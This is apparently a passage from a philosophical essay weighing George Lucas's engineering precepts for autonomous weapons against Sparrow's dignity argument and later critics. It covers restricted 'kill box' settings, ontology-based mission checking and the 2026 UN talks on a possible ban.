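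The authors' better reply is their choice of an undersea environment. Nautical charts show most structures on the seabed, and trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. The exceptions they list are the occasional whale, marine sanctuaries, drift nets and "perhaps James Cameron diving in the Mariana Trench." Their choice of environment matches the advice Lucas gave his Santa Clara audience.

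Sparrow accepts that such settings make targeting easier, and cites the 2013 paper on this point. He thinks that confining autonomous weapons to a carefully drawn "kill box" might greatly reduce the risk of attacks on illegitimate targets. In such an area, he suggests, commanders might sometimes be able to guarantee that destroying any military object present would be justified. The machine would then not have to assess proportionality, because people would have done so when they chose the place and time. He makes an exception for enemies who have surrendered or can no longer fight, since they are as hard to recognize in a small area as in a large one.

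Restricting the setting is therefore a form of human control, exercised before the attack. It suits Lucas's approach well, but it depends on the setting remaining as the commander judged it to be. If a research submarine entered the restricted area on the third day of the mission, a person or a machine would have to detect the change.

### Later designs

The Naval Postgraduate School group continued the work, though Lucas did not co-write its later papers. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a 2017 project page from the school, says that the law of armed conflict does not permit releasing uncontrolled robots with potential for lethal force at sea, and that naval officers must keep supervisory control even if they lose direct communications. It adds that distinguishing friends, foes and neutrals is much simpler on the ocean than on land.

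Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*, added an ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles that lets software check a set of orders for mistakes. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) extended this in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, giving each goal three exits, for success, failure and an approaching violation, so that the vehicle can respond to an ethical problem differently from a broken engine. The software can prove that a vehicle complies with its constraints in every possible course of a mission. The orders can also require the vehicle to consult a commander before it uses lethal force, which is much closer to what Asaro wanted than Precept 6 is.

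The proof, however, relies on a property called "canIdentify", which records that a given vehicle can recognize an approaching violation of a given constraint. Whoever describes the vehicle has to supply that fact. The authors say they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognize when it is about to breach a constraint. This was still an assumption nine years after the first paper, although the checking of orders had become far more rigorous.

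The group's evidence also comes largely from simulation. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* describes four standard missions and demonstrates key scenarios through simulated playback. Brutzman's project summary, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, includes scenarios in which aircraft help a sailor overboard or escort a lifeboat, and it presents field experiments as a goal.

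Recent civilian work has the same division. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a separate program that enforces ethical rules on a care robot in a rehabilitation center. Under one rule, the robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages the patient instead. If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

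In all 750 test cases, the program chose the action the rules prescribed, with an average delay of about 76 milliseconds. This suggests that checking rules need not slow a machine much, though waiting for a person's answer still would. But the researchers supplied the conditions by simulating what the robot perceived, and they used a simpler robot partly so that its perception would not affect the results. The program reliably alerted the nurse when it was told that the patient had a problem, but the tests did not measure whether the robot could detect the problem itself. The work does not concern weapons or Lucas, but the 2013 design has the same gap.

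Machine perception has improved a great deal since 2013, and trained recognition software can attach a confidence score to each answer. A vehicle could refer a decision to command whenever the score was low, which would take no moral judgment and would partly answer Sparrow. But trained software can give a wrong answer a high score, especially for things unlike its training examples. The score also applies only to what an object is, not to whether to attack it. A vehicle could correctly identify an enemy warship with a high score and still fail to detect that the crew was only trying to stay afloat.

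Testers can try nine sequences of success and failure, but they cannot try every possible sonar signal. They could only estimate how often the software errs, so Lucas would need another benchmark, which his precepts do not mention, for how often a weapon fails to ask a human when a competent officer would have asked.

Sparrow wrote in 2016 that it was hard to imagine a computer recognizing a disabled ship or a wounded soldier without human-level general intelligence. AI systems have since become much better at interpreting context, so his doubt is no longer decisive. A machine that could recognize a defeated crew might well know when to ask a human, but it would also be close to having the moral judgment that Lucas said weapons do not need. Lucas could reply that only the machine's behavior matters and that engineers can test it. But the engineers would then depend on the machine's judgment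 in the very cases they had not foreseen when they wrote its specification.

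## Whether killing by machine violates dignity and should be banned

If engineers built a weapon that never attacked a civilian and always consulted a person when a competent officer would have done so, it would satisfy Lucas's tests. Some people would still object to it because it would kill without any human deciding that the particular people it targeted should die.

Sparrow turns to this objection because he finds the others incomplete. He accepts that machines may target reliably in restricted settings, so he cannot rule out every use of autonomous weapons with arguments about errors. He still thinks the common intuition against "killer robots" is sound and looks for a principle behind it.

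### The argument from respect

Sparrow begins with "War and Massacre", a 1972 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that the rules of conduct in war rest on respect for persons. In Nagel's view, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject" and show an attitude toward him, not just toward the situation. Sparrow says it must be possible to kill someone while meeting this requirement, or the principle would forbid war altogether.

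Sparrow then applies the idea to the rule of distinction. A soldier who asks whether a man on the road is a fighter or a farmer is treating him as someone who may have a right not to be attacked. That acknowledges the man's humanity, even if he turns out to be a fighter and the soldier shoots him. This relation of respect holds between two agents, and when a machine decides to attack, one is missing. In some fundamental sense, he writes, "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live, and he finds this profoundly disrespectful.

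Sparrow's objection is that the machine wrongs even people whom a soldier could lawfully have killed, so a perfect reliability score does not answer it. A machine that killed 1,000 combatants and no civilians would pass Lucas's modified Arkin test, but Sparrow would still object to the killing of the combatants. He does not name Lucas in this argument, but it applies to Lucas because the test measures only compliance with the law and rules of engagement.

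### Missiles, mines and corpses

Sparrow himself raises the main difficulty, that the argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is not a moral agent, it may be more accurate to call it a tool that an officer uses to kill people. The relation that matters is then between the officer and the victims. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away is also unlikely to know who is there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If respect for the victims is possible with these familiar weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it should be impossible with autonomous ones.

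He adds that the comparison is not entirely favorable, since many people are uneasy about mines too. He also thinks advocates of autonomous weapons undermine their own defense, because the more they praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out an officer's intention. But he grants that a weapon with no agency of its own arguably does carry out that intention.

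Lucas is better placed here than most defenders of these weapons, because he never praised the machine's judgment. His premise that machines have no beliefs or intentions gave little support to his claim about specifications, but it counts against the idea that the robot itself does the killing. The "highly scripted" missions he favored may even fall outside Sparrow's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers only machines so complex that, even when they work perfectly, it is somewhat uncertain what they will attack and why.

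Sparrow therefore falls back on a weaker argument. He accepts that the officer is the killer and considers what the choice of weapon expresses. As Nagel acknowledged, what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though it causes the dead no suffering, because people understand it as contempt. Sparrow thinks people already understand killing by robot in a similar way. His evidence is a 2013 survey of US public opinion by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, which found high levels of hostility to the idea. He writes that exposing someone to death by robot means treating that person "like vermin".

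Sparrow uses this to answer the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom he cites for the view that the victim of a Hellfire missile dies the same death whether the missile comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. He replies that when an officer launches a robot, the means of killing is the robot, not the missile, and that a means can be wrong because of what it expresses.

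The survey is the weakest part of this argument. People who dislike the idea of killer robots may fear malfunctions, which has nothing to do with respect. Sparrow calls his interpretation the most plausible but does not test it against this alternative. The survey also covered Americans, who are more likely to launch such weapons than to face them and may not share a convention with the people they would target.

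Conventions can also change. Sparrow concedes in an endnote that if the campaign for a ban fails and the weapons become familiar, public revulsion may fade, as it did with artillery and submarines. His argument would then no longer hold. But he suspects that people will become more outraged at robots that kill, even as they get used to robots in civilian life.

### Whether the killer has to feel anything

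The philosopher Daniel Lim thinks arguments from dignity fail. *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) is aimed at Asaro and others, not Lucas. In it, Lim says that simply calling death by machine disrespectful assumes what critics of such killing have to prove. He quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who asked why an instant death from a machine's bullet must be worse than "being bludgeoned, lit on fire, or killed by a cruise missile strike."

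To meet this challenge, a critic must name something that human killers have and machines lack. Lim considers whether it could be emotion. Christof Heyns, for instance, wrote that a machine "cannot fathom the significance" of using force against a person. Lim replies that soldiers in combat hardly have time for such reflection, so the requirement would rule out many of them too. Emotion can also make killing worse. In 2007 an American helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that the gunner's feelings may have affected what he saw. Lim adds that nobody has shown that machines can never have emotions.

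These replies succeed against Heyns, but they don't affect Sparrow's weaker argument, which doesn't require the officer to feel anything. A general who has a corpse dragged through the streets degrades the dead man even if the general feels nothing. Lim himself accepts that people can be humiliated without feeling it, and gives the example of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television program.

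Horowitz's question is harder for Sparrow to answer. He would apparently have to say that people have come to accept cruise missiles but not robots. That fits his theory, but it makes the wrong of killing by robot seem to depend on what people are used to.

### What Precept 1 leaves open

Lucas's first precept is that a change of technology alone does not make a lawful mission unlawful. One of his examples is replacing a pilot with "demonstrably reliable software". But the precept does not cover weapons that treaties already forbid, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, or any means "otherwise judged" to be *mala in se*. Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons are *mala in se*, so Lucas cannot use the precept against him without first showing that they are not.

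Wallach had proposed classing lethal autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, alongside rape and biological weapons. In a footnote, Lucas concedes that this would make the precept's argument moot for autonomous weapons, but he dismisses Wallach's objection about accountability and says that the analogy with rape and biological weapons is not obvious.

Lucas's reply about accountability does not address Sparrow's weaker argument, which assumes that the officer is the killer and can answer for the killing. It is somewhat relevant to the stronger version, because Sparrow says that a commander cannot plausibly be acknowledging the victims' humanity where there is a responsibility gap. But by 2016 Sparrow no longer relied on that gap. Lucas wrote in 2013, so he could not have been responding to Sparrow's 2016 argument.

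Lucas's doubt about the analogy is more of a problem for Sparrow. Biological weapons can harm people beyond their targets, which a reliable machine need not do, and rape, unlike killing enemy combatants, has no lawful military purpose. Sparrow's comparison with mutilating corpses avoids the problem of harm to bystanders, but mutilation has no lawful military purpose either. He also mentions chemical weapons and cluster munitions as precedents, but people can condemn those for the suffering they cause or the civilians they kill. None of his examples is a weapon that strikes only lawful targets, adds nothing to their suffering, and is still evil in itself.

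The other precepts offer Lucas little help. Under Precept 3, a state owes its adversaries no fairness in technology, but a duty not to treat them like vermin is different from a duty to fight them on equal terms. The precepts don't specify what anyone owes an enemy soldier as a person beyond compliance with the law.

Lucas could write such a requirement as an engineering specification. It might forbid a weapon to attack people, or make it wait for a human to approve any attack on them, and engineers could test for either. But the requirement would also exclude some machines that his fifth precept makes it obligatory to use. He would probably refuse to add it, because he lists "culturally determined intuitions" among the incompatible things that people mean by ethics. He sees the resulting confusion as a reason to talk about specifications instead. Sparrow, by contrast, thinks a sufficiently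 shared intuition is part of what makes the killing wrong.

### A treaty or professional norms

The 2012 Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* brought the demand for a ban to a wide public. Sparrow cites it for its doubts that robots can obey the laws of war and for a legal basis on which states might prohibit them, the Martens clause of the Hague Convention. He connects the clause with a prohibition on weapons "contrary to the dictates of the public conscience." Lucas could accept the doubts about compliance, since his scheme keeps any weapon that fails its tests out of service. The Martens clause is harder for him to accommodate because, like Sparrow's argument, it gives weight to what the public finds abhorrent.

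Lucas responded to the report in another footnote. He called it "unquestionably well intentioned" but often poorly informed about technical details and highly misleading, though he did not identify any of its mistakes. He thought a ban would be unenforceable, and feared that it would hold back robots for natural disasters and humanitarian crises, which Human Rights Watch would not want to prohibit. He also called proposals for a ban premature and said they did not reflect most stakeholders' concerns. He expected states with little regard for international law to ignore a ban, which would weaken respect for the law as a whole.

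Whether a ban would hinder disaster robots, as Lucas fears, depends on how states word the treaty. A rule against machines that choose whom to attack would not stop a robot from searching rubble for survivors, but a ban on research might restrict software that weapons and rescue robots both use.

Enforcement is a more serious concern, as the treaty against antipersonnel mines shows. In 2011, Marchant and colleagues, including Lucas, noted that the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries had not joined it. Most states had joined, so a treaty can exist without the great powers. But their absence would weaken a ban on autonomous weapons more, because they are among the leading developers of these weapons.

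Sparrow answers the complaint, which he attributes to Arkin, Anderson and Waxman, and Schmitt and Thurnher, that a ban is premature because nobody can judge robot weapons before seeing how they perform. He does not mention Lucas. He replies that if using the weapons is disrespectful, their performance doesn't matter. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts the argument from respect, but it does not help campaigners who want a ban because they expect the machines to make mistakes. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report came out before Lucas's essay, and it is unclear whether the organization or the wider campaign ever answered him by name.

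Sparrow admits to some unease about creating a class of intrinsically evil weapons by treaty, since people are supposed to be able to recognize such weapons without one. He points out that states once regarded chemical weapons as legitimate and prohibited them only after a long argument. He thinks that if the campaign succeeds, people will say the treaty recognized something that was already true.

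Lucas preferred soft law. Marchant and colleagues had reviewed it alongside treaties and changes to the law of war, and had called for a public discussion before anyone deployed lethal autonomous robots. As Lucas describes their suggestion, the people who develop and use a technology work out and agree on the limits of acceptable conduct, then write them down as best practice. They can begin without waiting for governments, and they include people who know how the machines work. But the enemy soldiers these machines would kill have no part in the agreement, though Lucas faulted the ban for neglecting stakeholders.

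Soft law is also no easier to enforce than a treaty against a state that disregards both. Lucas seems to have felt the need for something stronger, because not all of his precepts are soft. Anyone who fails to comply with Precept 11, on the compulsory seminar, becomes criminally liable for any phase of their work. A professional association cannot impose criminal liability by agreement, so a legislature would have to, and Lucas would need some of the binding law he hoped to do without.

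### Lucas's later book and a current critic

Lucas returned to these questions in *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2023). According to PRIO's summary, the book is about governance through existing law and the professional norms of engineers, soldiers and medical workers. These norms oblige them to avoid reckless endangerment and criminal negligence, and the book examines how the professions might improve their voluntary constraints. It continues Lucas's program of 2013, when he said that his precepts could be adapted to cyberwarfare and the enhancement of soldiers.

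According to the summary, proposals for changing governance closely follow critics' fears that the technologies will spread, cause unforeseen destruction and escape regulation. The summary does not mention dignity or human control. The book had some readers outside military ethics, and Levi Checketts (2024) reviewed it in *Theology and Science*.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to treating ethics as a design problem at all. Her chapter "Engineering Moral Failure?" appears in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025). Schwarz does not discuss Lucas, but one of her main targets is Riesen, who used Lucas's remark about the system as a whole. She criticizes Riesen for borrowing the idea of a tolerance level from engineering.

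Schwarz argues that such reasoning moves attention from the people killed to the people who kill them. Her clearest example is a 2022 article in which Cappuccio and colleagues reason that only beings with a conscience can be traumatized by an order to kill, that armies must minimize trauma, and that armies must therefore replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. She objects that this treats the harm to the killer, rather than the killing, as the problem to solve. She holds that moral responsibility exists only between human beings who know that they are vulnerable to one another, so nobody can transfer any of it to a machine.

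Schwarz also describes how a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk, and had delayed the braking for the driver's comfort. The safety driver was not paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, the company escaped legal responsibility, and in Schwarz's view nobody took responsibility for the death.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Lucas. He agrees that machines cannot be responsible, forbids operators to give up their accountability, and would have required compensation for the pedestrian's death if a random error had caused it. But the crash shows what can happen when a specification omits something important. Schwarz's complaint that design replaces moral argument closely fits Lucas's 2013 essay, in which he dismissed much of the ethical debate as "futile hand-wringing over the ambiguities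 of moral discourse."

She sets aside the defensive systems that have detected and attacked incoming threats since the late 1970s. The armed forces that use these systems still have to decide how often one may fail before they withdraw it, and they cannot derive that number from an account of human vulnerability.

### The 2026 decision in Geneva

Governments discussed a treaty again in November 2026, at a week-long United Nations conference in Geneva. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Brazil and five other countries had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the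 United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Lucas predicted that many of the relevant parties would find a ban unacceptable, and he was largely right. The talks operate by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. But he expected resistance especially from states with little regard for international law, and did not single out his own country. His claim that a ban would not reflect the concerns of most stakeholders looks weaker, at least if the stakeholders are states, because most states supported work toward a treaty.

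It is also hard to keep calling a treaty premature. Lucas never said what would make one timely, and 13 years have passed since he wrote. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have already seen limited use in conflict zones. Campaigners want rules before such weapons become too common to regulate easily. If Sparrow is right, they have another reason to hurry, because his argument for a ban will no longer hold if people become used to these weapons.

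If governments agree on a nonbinding text in 2028, it will be a form of soft law. But diplomats will have written it, not the engineers and officers whom Lucas wanted to draw up the norms.
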